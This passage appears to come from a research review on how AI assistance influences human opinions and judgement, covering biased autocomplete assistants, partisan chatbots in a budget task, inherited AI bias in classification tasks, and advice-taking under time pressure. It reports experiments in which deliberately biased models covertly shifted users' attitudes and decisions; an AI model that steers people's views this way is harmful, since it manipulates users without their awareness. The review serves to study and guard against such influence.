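The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. They could therefore compare opinions between groups but could not measure how each person's opinion changed. They also could not separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading its arguments.

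### Reading the same arguments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

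On a scale from 1 to 5, the assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than the control group did. That is about 12 percent of the scale, roughly the effect of an open conversation with a persuasive model, though the topics and measures differ. The list had a weaker effect.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned left or right depending on the topic. Its users' opinions shifted toward its side, while the control group's did not.

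About 30 percent of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Since this was their choice, they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer suggestions, so this group probably started further from the assistant's position than average. That would make the shift look smaller than it was.

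In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

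By contrast, the strongest warning of partisan slant had weakened persuasion by 28 percent in the conversations about economic misconceptions, perhaps because it made people warier. The same reduction in the assistant's effect would be only about an eighth of a point, which an experiment with 1,097 people in several groups could easily fail to detect. So the warnings clearly didn't remove most of the effect, but they may have weakened it a little.

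### Three explanations

One possible explanation is that people paid by the task accept suggestions to finish sooner. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant's effect on the text was nearly twice as large among people who took less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes (0.38 and 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1), so haste probably explains part of the change in the text. It can't by itself explain the change in attitudes, because agreeing with the assistant in a later survey saves no effort, and people who accepted no suggestions also changed their attitudes.

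People who use a writing assistant may be saving themselves thought rather than time. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 other people while showing them replays of their writing sessions. On average, the assistant's users took 31 percent of their text from it but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, because they spent so long reading suggestions. Several interviewees said that judging a ready-made sentence was easier than coming up with one. Two eventually accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

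Users might also take the suggestions as a sign of what other people, or at least well-informed people, think. In the 2023 experiment, 84 percent of those who agreed with the assistant said it was knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees began to believe their assistant because it seemed to write like someone who had researched the topic. But a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, even though it should give much the same impression if readers know where it came from. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, which would require varying what users believe about the source of the suggestions, for example by telling some users that the suggestions reflect majority opinion.

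The third explanation, self-persuasion, is that people are convinced by arguments they produce themselves. Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, tested this in a field experiment on obeying a rule. People complied more whether they were given arguments for the rule or asked to think of their own, but only those who thought of their own came to see the rule as more important. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, offers three possible reasons. People discount their own ideas less than other people's, don't feel pushed, and choose the arguments they find most compelling.

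Bhat and colleagues show how an assistant's suggestions can come to feel like the user's own ideas. When a suggestion appeared, their interviewees stopped thinking about what to say and considered whether they agreed with it. If they broadly did, they kept it and added their own examples. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic. The interviewees felt in control throughout, which may have made them easier to persuade, since *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* found that self-persuasion works better on people with a strong sense of agency.

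The session logs fit this account. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics and compared how often each assistant suggested a topic with how often its users wrote about it. The frequency of suggestions accounted for 85 percent of the variation in how often topics appeared in the final essays, and 51 percent in the text that people typed themselves. Part of this relationship reflects users' influence on the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had written. Someone who wrote about addiction, for example, got more suggestions about addiction. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to the favourable or critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about different topics, which suggests that the assistants also influenced what people wrote about.

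Psychologists disagree about why writing changes attitudes. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci lists three possibilities: people change their view to match what they wrote (cognitive dissonance), they infer their view from what they wrote (self-perception), or the arguments come to mind more easily afterwards (biased scanning). The classic dissonance account predicts a larger change when people feel free to refuse the task. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024) summarises a replication across many laboratories in which people who wrote an essay against their own view changed more than people who wrote a neutral one, but having a choice made no significant difference. The lead researcher, Vaidis, said this calls into question whether such experiments are robust evidence for dissonance, according to the Association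 for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

Biased scanning best explains why people who accepted no suggestions also changed their views, although they may still have written more favourably in their own words. A cleaner test of self-persuasion would have a second participant watch a recording of the first participant's session, including the suggestions, without typing anything. If the watcher's views changed as much, the writing would not be the cause.

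### A mayor's budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested decisions as well as opinions. They asked 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide the remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants submitted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants conversed with it instead of receiving autocomplete suggestions, but they used it as a collaborator on their own work, and nearly half asked for its opinion.

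Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved about 8 percent the other way. Belonging to the opposite party therefore offered little protection. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently, with the conservative one, for instance, emphasising security.

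In another task, the same participants asked the chatbot about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On some topics, Democrats again moved toward the conservative chatbot's views, and Republicans toward the liberal chatbot's. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction. It did so even though it had refused to take a position on 76 percent of the questions in a standard political test.

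About 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced the chatbot's influence, though their sample was small for such a comparison. This is consistent with the failure of the warnings. They also report that people who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected, but the evidence for this is weak. People rated their own knowledge, and only one of about a dozen comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance.

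### Assistants that nobody has biased

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately biased the model. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. A model then wrote its own version from each writer's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion.

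Writers changed the AI versions of their paragraphs only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were minor. In 63 percent of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers of the AI versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. These distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph.

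Most writers said they didn't want to appear more extreme. In a follow-up, the researchers warned some writers of this effect, but those writers edited no more than the others. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference either. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 percent. A company that sells writing assistants therefore has little commercial reason to use this method.

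Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. If the 2023 experiment is a guide, the change in text could also change the writers' opinions, though by less, but nobody has shown this for an assistant without a built-in bias.

### People who draft policy papers

None of these studies tested people who draft policy papers for a living, so applying their results to officials is partly guesswork. Officials may well edit more carefully than paid volunteers, and many know their subject far better than Fisher and colleagues' participants knew covenant marriage. But a civil servant who has just changed posts may have to write about a subject she barely knows, with few views of her own to compare the draft against.

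Officials also often have to set out a minister's position rather than their own. The replication on essay writing suggests that doing so could still change their beliefs, because having no choice about the essay did not clearly stop it from changing people's views.

The effect on readers doesn't depend on what the official believes. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones, and that the gain came from the paragraphs the AI had distorted most. If the desk officer's draft makes her sound surer of an attack than she is, the minister may respond to a level of confidence that nobody in the ministry has. The CIA expects its analysts to keep drafting separate from thinking, but the members of the public in these experiments did not manage to do so.

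Warnings on the screen probably won't help much. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, which makes sense if suggestions influence people by interrupting their thinking. The desk officer could record her 45 percent estimate and her reasons before she asks for a draft, although a model rewriting her paragraph may still make it sound more certain.

Requiring people to give reasons has better evidence behind it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a short justification accepted 41 percent,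 and they accepted the sound suggestions at least as often. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, though, the requirement raised the median time for the decisions from two minutes to five. Many justifications were also empty, such as "extra evidence always nice".

Tao and colleagues measured which suggestions students accepted but did not measure what the students came to believe. If people change their minds by persuading themselves, an official who has to explain why she accepts a suggestion may reject more of the bad ones and believe more firmly in those she accepts.

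## Do people keep an AI's bias after its help ends?

When people answered the opinion questions after writing with the biased assistants, their views had still shifted. Judgements of fact allow a stricter test than opinions about the death penalty, because they can be right or wrong. Researchers can check whether people repeat an AI adviser's mistakes when they later work alone.

Inherited bias is an AI system's systematic error (one that always leans the same way) that people keep making after the system's help ends. Suppose the desk officer's model overrates the danger whenever a troop build-up includes field hospitals, and her ministry discovers the fault after a year and withdraws the model. If she has learned the same error, she will keep overrating the danger without the model. Leaving the final decision to her would not have helped either, because she would share the error she was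 supposed to catch.

### An AI that was wrong about one kind of picture

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each made of 2,500 dark or light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The researchers told half of them that a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and gave the other half the opposite rule. Everyone practised first. (The examples below use the "dark means positive" version.)

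Some participants also saw a label above each picture, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures. It was wrong for all ten pictures with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. None of these appeared among the first ten pictures, so participants saw the AI give correct labels first.

The first experiment measured only the AI's influence while people were using it. Among 169 psychology students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten critical pictures, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

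In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online judged the same 60 pictures, then 25 more that everyone judged without help. People who started with the AI got 35 percent of the critical pictures wrong while they had it and 18 percent wrong afterwards. A control group that never had the AI got 6 percent wrong in the first phase and 5 percent in the second. Both groups made almost no errors on the other pictures that had a right answer, so the AI had not simply made its users careless.

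Under the rule, a picture with 1,000 dark cells and 1,500 light ones is negative, but the AI had labelled every such picture positive. After the AI's help ended, people who had used it still called 18 percent of these pictures positive, compared with 5 percent in the control group, so about 13 of every 18 errors were due to the earlier help. Vicente and Matute also showed people pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled and for which the rule gives no answer. Former users gave the answer that matched the AI's bias 58 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the control group.

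People probably differed much more than these averages show. The former users' error rates averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, which suggests that many made no such errors and a minority made a lot.

The third experiment tested whether doing the task alone first would protect people from the AI's bad advice. Its 197 participants judged 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others starting alone. Those who started alone got 7 percent of the critical pictures wrong, then 37 percent once the AI's labels appeared, so practice had not protected them. Those who started with the AI got 37 percent wrong with it and 33 percent without it, a drop that could be due to chance. About 81 percent of all participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The researchers did not retest those who started alone once the AI's help had ended,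 so practice might still reduce how much of an error people keep.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. The first is that people may have stopped looking closely at the pictures and needed time to start again. If so, their errors should have faded during the unaided phase, but in the third experiment they did not clearly fade. The second is that people learned a new rule. All the AI's labels fit the rule that a sample is positive once about 40 percent of its cells are dark. Someone who had learned that rule would also call an evenly split sample positive, as former users tended to do. A desk officer might similarly learn a lower threshold for calling a build-up an attack, and apply it to cases the model never assessed.

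### Medical students and warnings

Two later papers repeated the task. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 medical students. Those who had used the AI also kept its bias after its help ended, choosing the answer it had favored on 76 percent of the evenly split pictures, compared with 39 percent in the control group.

The students also seemed to keep some of the AI's good advice. On pictures the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors, while the control group got 2 percent wrong. This benefit is less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the test appears to treat each student's many judgements as independent.

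*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) then tested whether warnings reduce inherited bias. Its third experiment, with 243 people, is the most useful because it included a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows error rates on the critical pictures in the experiments with such a group.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI | Never had the AI, same later phase |
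|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, 2023 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Medical students, 2025 | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Online participants, no warning, 2026 | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Online participants, warned, 2026 | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, 45 to 74 percent of the errors the AI had added remained after its help ended. A warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes hardly changed how often people followed the wrong labels, but those who were warned made fewer of the same errors afterwards.

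Warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly in inherited bias, which is the comparison that tests the warning. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning reduced the bias, because only unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. Their other two experiments also suggest that warnings help, but not conclusively. In one, the general warning roughly halved errors across both phases. In the other, telling people that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced their errors, more clearly while they were using it than afterwards. Warnings did not measurably change how people judged evenly split pictures in either experiment. Warnings probably help somewhat, whereas they did not help users of the writing assistants. But Vicente and Matute also cite research in which a warning about bias made people distrust a fair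 model.

The effect is therefore repeatable, but the same researchers and their collaborators ran all of these experiments, using one task. Tests by other teams on other tasks would better show how general it is.

### How a slight bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines how an AI can pick up a slight human bias, enlarge it and pass it on. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time.

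The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, the model answered "sad" 65 percent of the time. It was 96 percent accurate when trained on correct answers, so the bias came from the human data. People had been right only 63 percent of the time, and a model that learns from such unreliable answers can predict them better by favoring the more common one. When the researchers trained the model on random answers, 53 percent of which were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. This is the best strategy available, because always answering "sad" matches 53 percent of such answers, whereas randomly answering "sad" 53 percent of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50 percent.

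Fifty new people then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the model, they had answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While they worked with it, the share of "sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.7 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 percent in the last.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the sequence with people in place of the model. The people who learned from the first group's answers said "sad" 55 percent of the time, which was not a clear increase in the bias. The next group saw those answers and showed no clear change from their own starting level (51.5 percent compared with 50.6).

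The model's bias was three times as large as the people's, so this result does not show that people resist a human's bias but absorb an equal one from a machine. To separate the effect of the bias's size from the effect of believing it came from an AI, the researchers switched the labels. Participants' bias grew both when they saw the model's answers labeled as a person's and when they saw human answers labeled as an AI's, but it grew less than when they knew they were working with the model. Both the size of the bias and the belief that it came from an AI seem to matter. Participants changed their answer about 32 percent of the time when they thought an AI disagreed with them, and 11 to 17 percent of the time when they thought a person did.

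The experiment ran the loop once, from people to a model and back to people. Nobody trained a second model on the more biased answers, so it's unclear how much further the bias would grow. A government could create a similar loop by training a model on its analysts' past assessments and then giving it to the analysts who write new ones.

Learning from an AI can also improve judgement. In another of the experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots in a moving cloud were going right. Their own estimates became more accurate as they worked with an accurate algorithm, and rose by only about 2 points as they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally.

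In the tests with faces and dots, people gave their own answer first, so they weren't copying the AI's. But they were still using the AI, so these tests are weaker evidence of inherited bias than the tissue experiments. Another experiment, with 100 people, did test for bias after exposure to the AI's output had ended. Some participants looked at pictures of "financial managers" made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. They were then asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of real people. They chose the white man 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before they saw the pictures. Participants who looked at abstract patterns instead did not choose him more often than before.

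### Biased hiring advice

Hiring is closer to an official's work than counting cells is, because it involves weighing several qualities and seldom has one right answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI*. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people in that study who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time, while people without AI advice chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

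The comparison with people who chose without AI is strong evidence that biased advice influences recruiters while they receive it, but it doesn't show whether the influence lasts. Testing that would require the same recruiters to keep choosing after the recommendations ended, alongside others who had never received any.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also measured an AI's influence during assistance. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure for every error they flagged. If people mostly go on to repeat the errors they accepted, making corrections laborious could also leave them more biased after the AI's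 help ends.

### Minutes, not months

None of these experiments shows how long inherited bias lasts. The tissue task in the 2026 experiments took about 14 minutes in all, so the unaided phase began within minutes of the AI's last label. Glickman and Sharot call the duration of the effect they found an open question.

The longest observation follows a single clinician over three years. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a silent trial at the Toronto children's hospital, in which a model made predictions about children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, but no one used them to guide care. The clinician, Rickard, still began to anticipate the model's outputs, and the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80 to 58 percent. SickKids calls this "induced belief revision" and considers it beneficial because the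 children had fewer scans. The case suggests that a specialist can absorb a model's way of judging. But it is weak evidence, because it covers one person with no comparison group, and she could have changed her practice over three years for other reasons.

The participants also had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's advice, because they had learned the rule for classifying samples minutes earlier and the medical students' training gave them no advantage with an invented disease. Joseph Kvedar, a Harvard dermatologist quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, said that the 2023 study has very limited implications for physicians because it tested neither trained professionals nor real diagnostic tools. Vicente and colleagues argue that the danger could be greater in complex work, since people absorbed an error they could have spotted by looking. An analyst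 has far more to weigh than the colour of cells, and may not learn for months whether she was right. But she may also remember 20 years of cases, and the study did not test whether specialists shift their standards of evidence as novices do.

### What a test with analysts would need

To measure how much an AI tool harms its analysts' judgment, an agency would need to compare them with analysts who never used it. Switching the tool off and checking whether the same analysts do better would understate the harm. In the 2023 experiment, people's error rate with the AI was 17 percentage points higher than after they stopped using it, but 29 points higher than that of people who had never had it.

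Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the "skilling effect" as the average result for people who had help up to a certain point and then lost it, minus the average result for people who never had help. To measure it, they propose randomly assigning some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. This separates the effect of first receiving help from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use.

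For analysts, the researchers would also need cases with known answers, such as disguised crises from the past. They could give one group a version of the model with a consistent error, a second group a version with the opposite error, and a third group an accurate version. The analysts would then judge new cases alone on the same day, a week later and some months later. If all three groups did worse after losing the model, they would probably have lost practice. If the first two groups erred in opposite directions, they would have kept the bias of the version they used. Because the errors would be deliberate, the researchers would have to keep the study separate from live assessments and correct the analysts at the end.

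If analysts had the same difference in error rates and the same spread as the online participants of 2023, the study would need only about 55 analysts per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect immediately after the help ended. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 220, nearly as many people as the whole West Point experiment. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's decisions don't depend on whether someone else has the tool, but analysts read each other's drafts, so an analyst who never used the model could pick up its bias from a colleague. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole teams to each condition, which would require still more analysts. They would also have to prevent updates to the model until the last analyst had stopped using it.

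## How much do people follow advice, and what does time pressure change?

People can keep an AI adviser's bias only if they first follow its advice. In the tissue experiments they had to accept or reject a label, but an official who estimates the chance of an attack can also move part of the way toward the AI's estimate. Most people move less than halfway. Hurrying them often makes them follow advice more, but in some experiments it made no difference or had the opposite effect.

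### The weight of advice

Psychologists measure this movement with the judge-advisor experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In its usual form, the participant, or judge, gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. These three numbers determine the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

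Suppose someone first estimates 40, hears an adviser say 80 and settles on 52. She has moved 12 of a possible 40 points, so the weight she gave the advice is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The desk officer in the foreign ministry began at 20 percent, read the model's estimate of 60 and ended at 45, which gives a weight of 25/40, or about 0.63.

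That is high. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be a little lower, because the pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights were never published. In most of these experiments, the advice was a number on a screen from someone the judge never met. The desk officer also read arguments and received an answer to her objection.

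Bailey and colleagues treat a weight of 0.5, which averages the two estimates, as rational. This is right if judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points, the typical error of the average is 10/√2, or about 7.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. At the average judge's weight of 0.39, it is 10 × √(0.61² + 0.39²), or about 7.2 points, so the judge's caution would barely increase the typical error.

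In practice, the loss of accuracy is larger, partly because an average weight can hide very different habits, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. If 39 people in 100 adopted the advice outright and the other 61 ignored it, the average weight would still be 0.39, but nobody would have combined the two estimates and the typical error would stay at 10. According to *Seeking advice*, people combine their own estimate with the advice only some of the time.

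The other reason is that some advisers are much better than the judge. If the adviser's typical error is 5 points and the judge's is 10, the best weight on the advice is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8, which reduces the error to about 4.5. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.39 has an error of about 6.4, so she would do better to copy the adviser. *Leaving money on the table* reports a consistent result from an experiment in which 127 people used a diagnostic aid to detect a signal. Their performance fell furthest short of the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

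All of this assumes that the adviser is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. If a model always overstates the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points, that bias raises the estimate of a judge who gives it a weight of 0.39 by about 8 points each time.

### Why people hold back

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to give advice too little weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* attributes to them the explanation that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* adds that people discount advice more when they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice.

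People underweight advice even when they have evidence of how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every judgement, and in one experiment the researchers also told them how they compared with the adviser. Participants gave better advisers more weight but still favoured their own judgements, and on average missed 13 percent of the accuracy they could have gained.

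But these participants still didn't know the adviser's reasons. If people discount advice because they don't know the reasons for it, they should discount a language model's advice less, because it gives reasons at length. The evidence on this is mixed. The desk officer's 0.63 is invented, so it isn't evidence. In the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, average belief fell from about 82 to about 65 while the model argued for something near 0, which is a weight of only about 0.2. However, those participants started out more convinced of their beliefs than most people are of a guess at the distance between two cities.

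People follow advice more closely when the adviser is described as better. In their meta-analysis, Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. They could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35 percent of the results, so it's hard to say how well people detect quality for themselves. When the description was neutral, people moved 55 percent of the way on uncertain or subjective questions, such as stock forecasts, and 35 percent on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar. Officials' hardest questions are closer to stock forecasts. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, and Bailey and colleagues did not examine the expertise of the person receiving the advice.

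### When the adviser is an algorithm

Research on algorithms seems to contradict itself. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, became less willing to use it, even when it had done better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. (The national security professionals they also tested behaved differently.)

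The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' mostly had not. Participants in the aversion experiments were also often choosing between the algorithm's forecast and their own, so part of the aversion may be egocentric discounting, the common tendency to give one's own judgment more weight than advice. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, proposes that people also tend to reject algorithms on tasks they consider subjective and welcome them on tasks they consider objective.

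Experiments on face matching, a task with a right answer, mostly show that people adjust how much they follow an AI based on what they know about it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which participants followed an AI more when researchers told them it was more accurate, though its actual accuracy never changed. In another experiment it describes, participants trusted an AI's judgement more than a person's but performed about equally well with either.

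An official who asks a model about a neighbouring country's intentions may distrust its advice because the question calls for judgement. But she seldom finds out quickly whether the model was wrong, so she lacks the experience of seeing it err, which made Dietvorst and colleagues' participants wary of algorithms.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast and then revised it after seeing recommendations from AI advisers. When they saw two, from a "personal" AI and an "enterprise" AI, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. Someone who thought all three forecasts were equally good would do roughly the same, so participants hardly discounted the AIs' advice. If the two AIs tended to make the same errors, this was still too much weight to give them, because a second opinion that repeats the first one's errors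 adds little. An official who checks one language model against another could easily rely on them too much for the same reason.

### What a deadline does

A deadline may leave the desk officer too little time to form a view before she sees the model's answer, or too little time to check that answer, and it may also make her anxious. An experiment that simply hurries people cannot separate these effects.

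Early experiments found that hurried people rely more on machines, and that this can help them. As Tunstall and Rice describe in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), Rice and Keller (2009) gave people a highly reliable aid for detecting targets. People with enough time often ignored the aid and did worse than it would have alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit was smaller for targets that were easy to see.

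In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues also varied how reliable the aid was, using a simulated search for targets from a drone. Time pressure made people depend on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Pressure therefore seems to have increased reliance on the aid whether it was right or wrong.

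*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how much people rely on bad advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

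In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice together with the puzzle copied its wrong and second-best recommendations 51 percent of the time without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people kept working fast after the timers were removed, which would have hidden any effect of time pressure.

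For the second experiment, the researchers therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with or without timers for the full 20 minutes. The timers showed the time left in the session and a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which nobody enforced. The table shows the results without timers first, then with them. Choosing the second-best medicine counts as half right in the accuracy figures.

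| AI help | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Wrong or second-best advice copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86, then 44 | 66%, then 51% | n/a |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76, then 41 | 77%, then 74% | 41%, then 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79, then 55 | 79%, then 76% | 36%, then 44% |

This time, hurrying people clearly made them copy more bad advice when they saw it with the puzzle. Yet their accuracy hardly fell, while people without the AI became much less accurate. Hurried people with the AI probably followed good advice more often too, but Swaroop and colleagues did not report that separately. Some of the copying of bad advice was also sensible, because a second-best medicine still treated the patient and people could check it quickly.

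### Time to look and time to reconsider

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) independently limited the time people had to give a first answer and the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Less time before the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Less time to weigh the suggestion made people follow it less, the opposite of what one would expect from Rice and colleagues' work.

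Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could then change their own. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and the researchers told participants so.

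The system's help raised accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. This may be because people rely more on advice when they have had little time to form a view, but these people also had more room to improve. They could not check the system's answer because the faces were gone. When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate at all three speeds. But it was wrong about only two of the 26 pairs at each speed, so each participant had few chances to catch an error. An earlier version of the experiment with different faces showed the same pattern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

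Two further experiments limited the time for the whole decision, and their results conflict. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. They also caught fewer of its errors, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025). Giving people more information about how the system reached its advice helped at both time limits, but it did not cancel out the harm from the shorter one.

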